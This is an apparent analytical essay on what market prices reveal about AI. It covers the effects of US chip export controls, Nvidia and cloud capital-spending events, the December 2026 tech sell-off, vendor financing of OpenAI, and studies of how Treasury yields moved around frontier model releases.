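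Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) reported on 1 December that shares in Chinese AI chipmakers had surged in recent days, along with those of equipment makers, memory makers and suppliers to Huawei's Ascend chips. In October 2022, by contrast, shares in Chinese equipment makers fell by as much as a fifth. The earlier rules had cut Chinese chipmakers off from machines they needed, whereas the new one mainly cut their customers off from a competing foreign product. Investors may also have become more confident that Chinese companies could build the machines themselves.

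The rally came late, however, about two weeks after BIS published the rule. In an efficient market, prices should have moved at once. One explanation is that investors learned only gradually how much the rule would help Chinese chipmakers. Industry insiders quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) said the rule's effect would depend on how strictly the United States enforced it and how many chips Chinese factories could make. Another explanation is that rising prices attracted more buyers.

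The shares of large Chinese developers are harder to interpret. Alibaba's models could get worse because of the rule, but its sales could rise. The company warned on 19 November that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad, according to Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. But it also designs its own AI chips and gets most of its AI cloud revenue from China, where customers who can no longer rent Nvidia chips overseas might turn to Alibaba.

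### The seller's loss and the buyer's loss

Nvidia's losses from export controls don't measure how well the controls achieve their purpose of slowing Chinese AI. Suppose a Chinese developer pays $12,000 for an Nvidia chip that is worth $20,000 to its business. If the developer can no longer buy the chip, Nvidia loses $6,600 of profit, and its shares would fall equally whether or not the developer has a good alternative. The developer's loss does depend on the alternative. If a Chinese chip at the same price is worth $19,000 to the developer, it loses $1,000. If no other chip will do the job, it loses the full $8,000 difference between what the Nvidia chip was worth to it and the price.

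Evasion further weakens the link between Nvidia's share price and China's access to compute. When a Chinese company rents a restricted chip in Malaysia instead of buying an H20, Nvidia still sells a chip and the company still has its compute. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China itself. That is about a million chips, if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of servers and cooling. Nvidia's shares would hardly fall on news of a control that people can evade on this scale, and China would keep its compute. The shares would also hardly fall if investors thought Nvidia could sell the same chips to Americans, but China would then lose its compute.

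The share prices of Chinese AI developers are more relevant to the question but have a similar defect, because much of the developers' competition is with one another. If every Chinese developer lost half of its compute, each might keep its share of the Chinese market and most of its profit while all of them fell further behind the leading American developers.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) measures the effects directly, by comparing the accounts of Chinese companies on the Entity List with those of similar companies outside it. The accounts run from 2012 to 2024 and include many private companies, which have no share prices to study. Being on the list reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, but had no significant effect on measures that predict bankruptcy.

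The 58% cut in purchases is hard to reconcile with the gains of Chinese suppliers. In the example of a customer that spends $100 million, such a cut would leave only $42 million for Chinese suppliers that used to sell $60 million. The suppliers in Liu and colleagues' study, which had to be listed on a stock exchange, may have served stronger customers than the average banned company. Alternatively, investors may have expected these suppliers to win business from Chinese companies that feared being banned next, or may have underestimated the damage.

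Liu and colleagues also found that companies spent more on research and applied for more patents after being added to the Entity List. A company can shrink and still invent more, particularly if the government pays for the research. But neither revenue nor patents measures how capable a company's AI models are.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) uses a measure closer to AI development. It compares how often people copied language-model projects and other software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in the weeks around four American policy decisions between August 2022 and December 2024. The records do not give a user's country, so the study assigns activity to China or the United States by the hour of the day. Because GitHub records times in universal time, most of Europe's working day counts as Chinese. Frequent copying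 would also show only that Chinese programmers were busy with language models, not whether the controls were failing or were forcing them to get more out of fewer chips.

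## What do reactions to spending plans, chip contracts and AI revenue reveal?

When Amazon tells investors how much it will spend on data centres, they learn roughly how much compute it plans to buy. After a model release, they have to estimate how many people will use the model and how many chips that will take. A supply contract usually states a quantity and a date, and a developer's revenue shows whether customers are paying enough to cover the cost of compute. None of these figures measures compute exactly. Capital expenditure also covers land, buildings and higher memory prices, and a customer that runs short of money may cancel or renegotiate its contract.

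### Why buyer and supplier can move in opposite directions

Suppose a cloud company announces that it will spend I dollars more than investors expected. Let B be the value today of the profits it will earn from the new equipment, and m the part of each dollar that suppliers keep as profit. Then:

change in the buyer's value = B − I

change in the suppliers' value = m × I

The suppliers gain whenever spending rises, but the buyer gains only if the equipment earns more than it costs.

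| Buyer's shares | Suppliers' shares | What investors may have concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | The company will buy more compute and earn a good return on it |
| Down | Up | It will buy more compute, but the return will be poor |
| Up | Down | It will buy less, and had been planning to spend too much |
| Down | Down | Its customers want less AI than it thought, so it will earn less and buy less |

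A rise in the discount rate would also push both down.

### Oracle and AMD sign contracts with OpenAI

On 9 September 2025, after the market closed, Oracle reported $455 billion of contracted future revenue, $317 billion more than three months earlier. Its shares rose 36% the next day, adding about $244 billion to its market value. Nvidia rose about 4%, and CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, rose about 17%. Investors seem to have expected chip purchases to rise and the companies that rent out chips to earn a good return.

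If Oracle kept 25 cents of each contracted dollar as profit, the new contracts would earn it about $79 billion in total. The gain in market value was three times that, so investors must have expected renewals, further contracts or much better margins.

The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay about $300 billion of the total over roughly five years, starting in 2027. OpenAI would owe about $60 billion a year, while its annualised revenue was then between $10 billion and $15 billion. Oracle's shares fell 6% on 11 September. The contract was good evidence of how much compute OpenAI wanted, but not of how much users would spend on AI, because OpenAI could honour it only by growing several times over or by raising money from investors.

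On 6 October 2025 AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with enough chips to use 6 gigawatts of electricity. AMD's shares rose 24%, adding about $63 billion to its market value, while Nvidia's fell 1%, a loss of about $50 billion. We would expect similar dollar moves like these if investors thought OpenAI was mostly switching suppliers. But if Nvidia's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2.5%, as assumed earlier, an ordinary day's movement was worth more than $110 billion, so Nvidia's loss could have been unrelated to the deal. We therefore can't tell from these prices whether investors expected more compute or just a different supplier.

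### The big spenders' plans

The table shows how shares closed on the first trading day after each company reported its results.

| Trading day | Company | News about capital expenditure | Its shares | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | Alphabet | Raised its 2025 plan from $85 billion to $91–93 billion | +2.5% | −2.0% |
| 30 October 2025 | Microsoft | Spent $34.9 billion in one quarter | −2.9% | −2.0% |
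| 30 October 2025 | Meta | Forecast a much larger increase for 2026 | −11.3% | −2.0% |
| 31 October 2025 | Amazon | Planned about $125 billion for 2025 | +9.6% | −0.2% |
| 29 January 2026 | Meta | Planned $115–135 billion for 2026 | +10.4% | +0.5% |
| 29 January 2026 | Microsoft | Spent $37.5 billion in one quarter | −10.0% | +0.5% |
| 5 February 2026 | Alphabet | Planned $175–185 billion for 2026 | −0.5% | −1.3% |
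| 6 February 2026 | Amazon | Planned about $200 billion for 2026 | −5.6% | +7.9% |

Meta announced higher spending in both October and January, but its shares fell 11% the first time and rose 10% the second. In January it also forecast more revenue than analysts expected, which gave investors some reason to think the spending was earning a return. Microsoft's shares fell on the same day in January. Growth in its cloud business had slowed slightly, and it disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its contracted future revenue.

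Amazon's announcement is the clearest case of the buyer's and supplier's shares moving in opposite directions, but Amazon lost more value than the extra spending alone would explain. Its planned spending was about $53 billion above the roughly $147 billion analysts had expected. Even if investors thought the extra equipment would earn nothing, Amazon's market value should have fallen by only about $53 billion, but it fell by about $130 billion. Investors may have expected similar extra spending in later years, or may have been reacting to the weak profit forecast that Amazon gave with its results.

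Nvidia gained about $330 billion that day. If it had received the entire $53 billion and kept 55 cents of each dollar as profit, it would have earned an extra $29 billion. With a beta of 2, the S&P 500's 2% rise accounts for about half of Nvidia's gain, and some of the rest may have been a recovery from falls earlier in the week. Apart from these effects, the gain makes sense only if investors took one year's plan as a sign of many years of higher spending.

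On the other days Nvidia's shares moved much less, probably because investors had already expected most of the increase.

### Nvidia's results in November 2026

After the market closed on 17 November 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October, 103% more than a year earlier. Analysts had expected $108.7 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Q3 2027* (2026). Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, while analysts expected about $125 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026). The next day the shares rose 2.7% before closing 2.9% lower, according to the Associated Press's *Wall Street sees its longest losing streak since June* (2026).

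Nvidia's shares fell even though customers were buying more chips than analysts had forecast, possibly because the company had also beaten forecasts in each of the previous five quarters. Investors who had noticed the pattern would have expected more than the published forecast of $108.7 billion.

Another reason is in the details of Nvidia's forecast, which secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) summarises. Nvidia expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to fall from about 75% to 71–72%. The coming quarter also contained an extra week.

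| | Quarter to October 2026 | Forecast for the next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $115.8 billion | $130 billion |
| Weeks | 13 | 14 |
| Revenue per week | $8.9 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Gross margin | 74.9% | 71.5% |
| Gross profit per week | $6.7 billion | $6.6 billion |

Weekly revenue would grow by 4%, instead of the 12% that the totals suggest, and weekly gross profit would not grow at all. An investor could therefore sell the shares while believing the forecast and expecting the industry to install more compute than before.

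The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends mixed after Nvidia earnings, Fed minutes* (2026) instead attributed the fall to uncertainty after Jensen Huang's resignation the week before. AMD's shares rose that day and the main chip index fell only slightly, so the cause looks specific to Nvidia. Either lower margins or Huang's resignation could explain that. But the S&P 500 fell 0.2%, so under the earlier assumptions Nvidia's abnormal return was −2.4%, about one standard deviation, which is not statistically significant.

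Nvidia's orders from its own suppliers are more informative about demand. These commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. If the full $390 billion went into products sold at a gross margin of 71.5%, it would support almost $1.4 trillion of sales, about three years' worth at the current rate. Nvidia's managers could be wrong about demand, but they had committed a great deal of money based on their forecast.

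### Two explanations on 4 December 2026

Late on Thursday 3 December, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue target for the quarter. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). On Friday, Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss that day's deadline for filing its full quarterly report with the American financial regulator. Nvidia's shares closed 7.8% lower, and Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*, blamed both news stories for the wider sell-off.

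Other companies' returns help distinguish between the two explanations. The table combines Deutscher's figures with those in The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026), EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside Major Indexes* (2026) and Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

| | Link to the news | Change on 4 December |
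|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Rents compute to OpenAI | −12.2% |
| Oracle | Builds data centres for OpenAI | −9.4% |
| AMD | Has a contract to supply OpenAI | −8.0% |
| Broadcom | Designs chips with OpenAI and Google | −7.8% |
| Nvidia | Supplies most developers, late with its filing | −7.8% |
| SoftBank | Owns part of OpenAI | −7% |
| Micron | Makes memory for AI chips | −4.5% |
| S&P 500 | | −1.5% |
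| Anthropic | Competes with OpenAI | +4% |

The late filing concerned only Nvidia, so if it had been the main cause, Nvidia should have fallen further than AMD and Broadcom. It did not, but two facts weaken this evidence. AMD had fallen almost as far as Nvidia on 20 November, amid the reported accounting investigation at Nvidia, so investors evidently sometimes sell other chip companies on bad news about Nvidia. AMD and Broadcom also depend on OpenAI through their own contracts, so the filing could have done Nvidia some extra harm even if all three fell equally.

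The timing is better evidence. SoftBank's shares went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% before Tokyo trading ended at 1:30 a.m. Friday, New York time. By 4:12 a.m., CoreWeave was down 7.5% and its competitor Nebius 7.4% in US premarket trading, according to 新浪财经's *据报道OpenAI未达内部第四季度营收目标* (2026), which mentioned only the OpenAI report. Semafor's story probably came later. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says Fiscal Third-Quarter Filing Will Follow Dec. 4 Deadline* (2026) reported that Nvidia was down more than 7% before the market opened. Minute-by-minute prices would show how much of that loss came before Semafor published.

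The OpenAI report therefore explains most of the fall among cloud companies and probably a large part of Nvidia's. The filing also had some effect. After the close, Nvidia confirmed the delay and disclosed a "material weakness" in its internal controls, and its shares fell further, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). The analyst Gil Luria said investors would worry more about corrections to past results than about the delay. Nvidia said its earlier accounts contained no misstatement. Misstatements would also have made its reported sales a poorer guide to how much compute the industry was buying.

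A weak American jobs report the same morning does not explain the sell-off. The report lowered interest rates on government bonds, which should have helped shares of companies whose profits are expected far in the future, and more S&P 500 stocks rose than fell.

### Less demand for AI, or less money for OpenAI?

The rise in Anthropic's shares suggests that investors did not think customers had lost interest in AI. They may have concluded that OpenAI was losing business to Anthropic, although the shares may also have risen because index funds were about to buy them. Chipmakers' shares fell even though total demand for chips should have stayed about the same if customers were only switching developers.

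Nvidia's 7.8% fall corresponds to a permanent loss of 7.8% of its profits, or about $36 billion of yearly sales at its sales rate of about $463 billion a year. OpenAI was missing its target by only $10 to $12 billion of yearly revenue. Even if OpenAI would have spent all of that revenue on Nvidia's chips, the shortfall would explain at most a third of the fall.

But OpenAI pays for much of its compute with investors' money. That week it had reportedly cut the target of a funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. If slow growth makes investors less willing to fund it, its compute purchases could shrink by much more than its revenue. Under the contract reported in 2025, OpenAI would owe Oracle alone an average of $60 billion a year, more than its annualised revenue in November 2026. Oracle's shares closed below $100 on 4 December, half their price at the start of the year. 自由時報's *甲骨文股價重挫逾9％！OpenAI營收成長停滯，AI算力投資浮現債務風險*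 (2026) linked the fall to doubts that Oracle could recover its investment and carry its debts. The market seems to have reacted more to doubts about whether one heavily committed customer could pay than to the level of demand for AI.

### When the supplier provides the money

Some of OpenAI's money was to come from the companies that sell it chips. On 22 September 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia's shares rose about 4%, adding about $170 billion to its market value. That month Nvidia also agreed to pay for computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to anyone else, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion.

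Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on chips that cost $2.5 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $7.5 billion of gross profit, but no money has come in from outside. It has exchanged $2.5 billion worth of chips for a stake in the developer. If f is the fraction of a sale S that the supplier finances, and each dollar it invests buys a stake that is really worth v dollars, then:

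value of the sale to the supplier = S × [1 − f × (1 − v)]

If a supplier finances 30% of a $10 billion chip sale by buying a stake in the developer, and that stake is worth half of what it paid, the sale is worth $8.5 billion to the supplier. The developer gets the same chips as it would without the financing, so the sale still adds to the industry's compute, but it is weaker evidence that anyone will pay for the next order.

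AMD offered its own shares to OpenAI instead of cash. OpenAI may buy up to 160 million of them for one cent each as it takes delivery of chips and AMD's share price passes certain targets, the highest being $600. At that price the shares would be worth $96 billion. AMD expected the deal to bring in more than $100 billion of revenue over four years, including sales to other customers that followed OpenAI's lead. The higher AMD's shares rise, the more of its chip bill OpenAI can pay by selling them, so AMD's share price partly causes the sales it is supposed to predict.

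The largest cloud companies can pay for chips from the profits of their other businesses, so supplier financing probably matters most for other buyers. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the quarter to October 2026. Smaller AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and accounted for about 56% of the growth in data-centre sales. Many of these smaller cloud companies and other businesses use their own money, but Nvidia has invested in some, such as CoreWeave.

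A supplier's investment in a developer can still be evidence of real demand, since chipmakers see many customers' orders and may know better than other investors which developers will grow. The strength of this evidence depends on what the supplier gives up. If it has spare chips, each $10 billion stake costs it only the $2.5 billion it spends making them, so the investment pays off even if the stake is worth just $3 billion. If chips are scarce, the supplier could have sold the same ones to another customer for $10 billion in cash, so taking shares in the developer instead is much stronger evidence.

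## Do bond prices tell the same story?

Government bonds help show whether a rise in AI shares reflects higher expected profits or a lower discount rate, because a bond's payments are fixed. If investors pay more than before for the US Treasury's promise of $100 in ten years, the return they require has probably fallen.

That return is called the yield. If V is today's price of a bond that pays $1 in h years and nothing before then, its yield is:

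y = V^(−1/h) − 1

A bond that pays $100 in ten years and costs $64.39 yields 4.5%. If its price rises to $65.01, it yields 4.4%, so a ten-basis-point fall in the yield raises the price by about 1%.

An ordinary Treasury bond pays a fixed number of dollars, so its yield depends on expected inflation as well as the real interest rate, the return after inflation. Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) pay more when consumer prices rise, so their yields measure the real rate fairly directly.

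### Why faster growth and extinction should both raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates should reveal whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. They start from a standard formula, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ reflects how willing people are to let their consumption vary from year to year. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, the paper's benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%.

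People have little reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later or to be dead by then, so borrowers must offer them higher interest rates. A yearly extinction risk of 1% acts like extra impatience and adds about one percentage point to r.

Uncertainty has the opposite effect, because people save more when they might end up poor. If growth is uncertain and follows a bell-shaped distribution, the rule becomes:

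r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

Var is the variance of growth. If σ is 1, a standard deviation of 2% lowers the interest rate by only 0.02 percentage points, while a standard deviation of 10% lowers it by 0.5 points.

Share prices are harder to use for this purpose. If we ignore risk, the Ramsey rule implies that r − g in the Gordon formula equals ρ + (1/σ − 1)g. If σ is 1, growth drops out because the higher discount rate cancels the higher future profits. If σ is below 1, faster growth across the economy lowers share prices. Extinction risk lowers them whatever the value of σ.

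Chow and colleagues use inflation-linked bonds, and professional forecasts for 89 countries, to support the link between growth and interest rates. Real rates were higher where and when forecasters expected faster growth over the next ten years. Some earlier studies found a weak or even negative link, but many of them estimated expected inflation from past inflation. None of this evidence includes growth near 30%, and the link can fail in theory. For example, if people care only about how much they consume compared with others, growth that raises everyone's consumption gives them no reason to save less.

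### What the level of interest rates rules out

In an earlier essay, *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. By 31 March 2026 the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said the rate would still be far higher if investors were confident of explosive growth.

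It is not too low for them to see a serious chance of it. Suppose the real rate is 2% in normal times and 31% after an AI take-off, which would come in 20 years if at all. A promise of $1 in 30 years is then worth 55 cents today without a take-off and 4.5 cents with one. Averaging the two prices by their probabilities gives these yields:

| Chance of a take-off in 20 years | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
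| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 10.9% |

A 10% chance of a take-off can lower the bond's price by at most 10%, which barely changes a 30-year yield. So the March 2026 rate would be consistent with a 20% chance, if that chance were the only thing that had pushed the rate above 2%.

Treasury yields probably rose for reasons other than an expectation that consumers would become much richer. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reported that technology companies had already raised $250 billion of debt that year. In May, 30-year Treasury yields reached their highest level since 2007, which analysts blamed on this borrowing, inflation fears and changing expectations of Federal Reserve policy. Heavy borrowing by AI companies can push up interest rates even if nobody expects consumers to become much richer. MSCI's *The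 Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) cautioned that this effect is strongest when the companies' bonds are close substitutes for Treasuries, and that the two were becoming less interchangeable.

A reply to the original essay, *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, argues that low interest rates don't show that investors think AI is far off. Someone who expects AI soon gains little by betting on it in the bond market, because by the time the bet succeeds they will be either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. They could spend more now instead, but interest rates would move only if tens of millions of people did the same. An investor who sells long-term bonds short could still profit before AI arrives, but only if other investors change their minds by then.

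### Yields fell when new models came out

Changes in yields around model releases are less sensitive to government borrowing and other slow-moving influences. Chow and colleagues' theory predicts that yields will rise if investors learn that AI is progressing faster than they thought. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term Treasury yields instead fell around the 30 releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The average drop was more than ten basis points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, which covers an earlier version of the study with 15 releases, Andrews said he had thought any effect would be a rise in growth expectations.

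Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to judge whether a release was good news about AI progress. More than 1,900 participants had predicted when a single AI system would pass a demanding conversation test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier at the time of 17 releases and later at the time of 13. Yields fell clearly only around the releases where the forecast moved earlier.

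The table gives the probability that a change at least this large would arise by chance, corrected for testing many bonds. One test compares the releases with random dates, and the other shifts the price series in time.

| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted prices | 0.080 | 0.150 |
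| 17 with earlier forecasts | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | Shifted prices | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with later forecasts | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 with later forecasts | Shifted prices | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A significant result for one group and an insignificant one for the other do not prove that the groups differ. Ranking the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved gives better evidence. For ten-year TIPS, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.61 over the shorter window, so the more forecasters brought forward their predicted date for general AI, the more yields tended to fall. Over the longer window, the correlation is 0.22 and not significant.

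The result also has the same direction before 2024, in 2024 and in 2025, and when Andrews and Farboodi drop any three releases. For long-term bonds, it remains significant when they draw the comparison dates from Federal Reserve meetings or from days with inflation or employment reports.

Yields oddly did not rise when forecasters pushed back their predicted dates for general AI, possibly because those releases were not bad news. On a different Metaculus question, about whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, the average forecast rose by 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases and by 1.3 points around the 17. But that forecast was already above 95% by late 2023, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the first few models.

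### How much growth would explain the fall?

Andrews and Farboodi convert the fall into a change in expected growth using forward rates, the interest rates that today's bond prices imply for lending between two future dates. In their model, the forward real rate from year k to year h is roughly:

f = ρ + δ + γμ − (γ²/2)(h − k)v

Here μ is expected long-run growth in consumption, v is investors' uncertainty about that growth, and δ is the yearly chance of an event that makes money worthless. The parameter γ = 1/σ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. A change in μ or δ moves the forward rate equally at every horizon, but a change in v moves it more at longer horizons because an error in the expected growth rate compounds.

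They set k at ten years and found that TIPS forward rates fell by 0.098 percentage points around the average release. The fall was about the same at every horizon, so greater uncertainty explains little of it. If lower expected growth explains all of it and γ is 2, investors cut their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points per release (0.098/2).

Over 30 releases, this adds up to 1.47 percentage points. If investors had expected growth of 2% a year in late 2022, they would now expect about 0.5%, which is hard to believe. The alternative is that the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance fell by 2.93 percentage points. That chance must then have started at 2.93% or more, which alone would have added more to real interest rates than the entire 30-year rate of March 2026.

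Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions implausible. The model treats the economy as one investor who can insure against everything, and assumes that growth is unrelated to the chance of catastrophe. The result also depends heavily on γ, since a value of 5 would give a cut of only 0.02 points per release.

Adding up the rate changes on release days also leaves out what investors learned on other days. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* tracks a real interest rate for the five-year period that starts five years ahead. That rate has risen by about one percentage point since January 2023, although it tended to fall on the 43 days when leading developers released significant models. Investors may therefore not have become more pessimistic about growth overall.

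### Open-weight models and the opposite result

Björkegren added open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, Google and OpenAI to a list that already included DeepSeek's. Of his 47 releases, 23 were open and 24 closed. The table shows the estimated change in Treasury yields, in basis points, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after.

| Maturity | Open-weight releases | Closed releases | Difference |
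|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −4.5 | −9.8 | 5.3 |
| 5 years | +11.6 | −19.8 | 31.4 |
| 10 years | +12.8 | −19.5 | 32.3 |
| 30 years | +12.8 | −17.6 | 30.4 |

The falls in yields around closed-model releases are statistically significant at the three longer maturities, and so are the differences between closed and open releases. The rises around open releases are borderline significant. Averaging the two 30-year figures, weighted by the number of releases, gives only about −3 basis points, and Björkegren's own pooled estimate is also indistinguishable from zero. TIPS yields moved in the same directions but by roughly half as much, so part of the movement came from expected inflation.

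Companies of all kinds can build on open-weight models, so perhaps investors expected more of them to borrow for AI projects. But the regression has to separate the effects of releases that came very close together. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later, so their windows cover almost the same days. The regression can attribute a rise to one and a fall to the other only by assuming that every release of a given type has the same effect. The pattern persists when Björkegren drops one or two pairs of releases, although in some cases it is no longer statistically significant.

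Björkegren found no meaningful difference in yield changes between releases after which Metaculus forecasts moved earlier and those after which they moved later. Andrews and Farboodi, using the same Metaculus question, found that yields fell around releases that brought forecasts forward. The results may differ because Björkegren combined open and closed models, while Andrews and Farboodi's main list contains only closed ones. If faster progress lowers yields when the model is closed and raises them when it is open, the effects would cancel in a sample where half the models are open. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, they still found a fall in yields, but the evidence was weaker, as we would expect if open models have the opposite effect.

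Björkegren also looked at closed models separately. Yields fell further when forecasts moved earlier, in line with Andrews and Farboodi, but the estimate was so imprecise that it is only weak evidence.

The samples differ in other ways too. Five of Andrews and Farboodi's releases came after Björkegren's data end. They date Gemini 2.0 to 30 January 2025 and he dates it to 11 December 2024, so the two studies' 15-day windows for that model don't overlap. The studies don't directly contradict each other, but a result that depends on such choices deserves less confidence than its lowest p-value suggests.

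### Why would good news about AI lower yields?

The simplest explanation is that investors expect AI to reduce most people's consumption. Farboodi mentioned job losses as a possible reason in the MIT Sloan article, but said she had no specific evidence for it.

Total consumption might instead grow while the gains go to people who already own shares. People who own mainly bonds would then expect to become poorer, so they would save more. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. The extra return investors require on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss a model by Ricardo Caballero in which the gains go to wealthy people who save much of them, which pushes interest rates down.

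Such results depend on how the model divides the gains. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumed that households would control AI labour according to their wealth at the time AI arrived, and found that interest rates would rise substantially beforehand.

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Lustig, Kung and Paron, 2026) argues that faster growth makes government debt safer, because tax revenue rises with the economy but much of government spending does not. It estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would make American government debt worth $1.3 trillion (about 4%) more, and would lower nominal yields by about 70 basis points if investors fully recognised it. An earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study found that the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points per release. If the 70-basis-point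 estimate is right, that fall would mean investors raised their growth forecast by about 0.013 percentage points per release. Under the simplest explanation, that investors expected slower growth, they would have cut it by 0.049 points.

If the debt had become safer, insurance against an American government default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price. This result is not decisive, because Lustig and colleagues expect most of the effect to come through lower inflation and a smaller reward for holding long-term bonds. Their argument also fails if Congress spends the windfall on tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003.

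The result could still be due to chance. It held when the sample grew from 15 releases to 30, but the larger sample includes most of the original releases, so it is not an independent test.

The explanations make different predictions for shares:

| Why yields fell | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| Lower growth for everyone | Up only if AI profits or the lower discount rate outweigh weaker demand | Profits fall, but so does the discount rate |
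| Gains go to shareholders, who demand a higher reward for risk (Maresca) | Up if profits grow enough to offset the higher required return | Down unless their profits also rise |
| Wealthy people save more (Caballero) | Up | Up, as savers look for assets to buy |
| Safer public finances | Up if AI companies keep part of the gains | Up if profits grow with the economy |
| Chance | No regular pattern | No regular pattern |

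Andrews and Farboodi found no clear reaction in Nvidia or the S&P 500, but share prices are too volatile to conclude much from this. If Nvidia's daily returns have a standard deviation of 2.5%, its average movement over thirty separate 61-day windows would have to exceed about 7% to be statistically significant. Overlapping windows weaken the test further.

### When a rise in AI shares is not news about profits

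Small changes in yields can have a noticeable effect on share prices. Take a company for which r − g is 4%, and suppose yields fall by ten basis points around a release:

| Why yields fell | Change in r for shares | Change in g | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors accept a lower return | −0.10 points | None | +2.6% |
| They expect slower growth, with γ of 2 | −0.10 points | −0.05 points | +1.3% |
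| They expect faster growth and safer public finances | None | +0.014 points | +0.4% |

The share price rises in all three cases, even when investors have become more pessimistic about growth. So a 1 or 2% rise around a model release is weak evidence of higher expected profits unless the analyst also checks bond yields.

Comparing AI companies with others removes only part of the problem, because companies whose profits lie further in the future gain more when yields fall. Björkegren estimates that 30-year yields fell by 4.7 basis points between the day before a closed release and five trading days after it. That would raise a company's price by 2.4% if its r − g were 2%, but by only 1.2% if its r − g were 4%. Borri and colleagues found a raw gap of 1.73 percentage points between their top and bottom groups over a similar window, so interest rates could account for much of the gap if the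 groups' r − g differed this much.

Interest rates matter far less for the largest moves, since they would have to rise by about 0.8 percentage points in a day to cause a 17% fall like Nvidia's. In the sell-off of 4 December 2026, government bond yields fell, which would not explain the losses. The remaining explanations are lower expected profits or a greater fear of risk.

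## Do the price moves reflect information, or attention and stories?

When investors sell because they expect lower profits, they may know something important, or they may only have heard the same story as everyone else. Economists have well-documented examples of both.

### The metal in the hydrogen bomb

In the early 1950s the economist Armen Alchian worked at RAND, a research organisation that advised the American military. His colleagues wouldn't tell him which metal went into the new hydrogen bomb, so he looked up which companies produced the likely metals and asked a stockbroker for their share prices. Shares in the Lithium Corporation of America had risen far more than the others. He wrote a memo that correctly named lithium, and the head of RAND told him to withdraw it.

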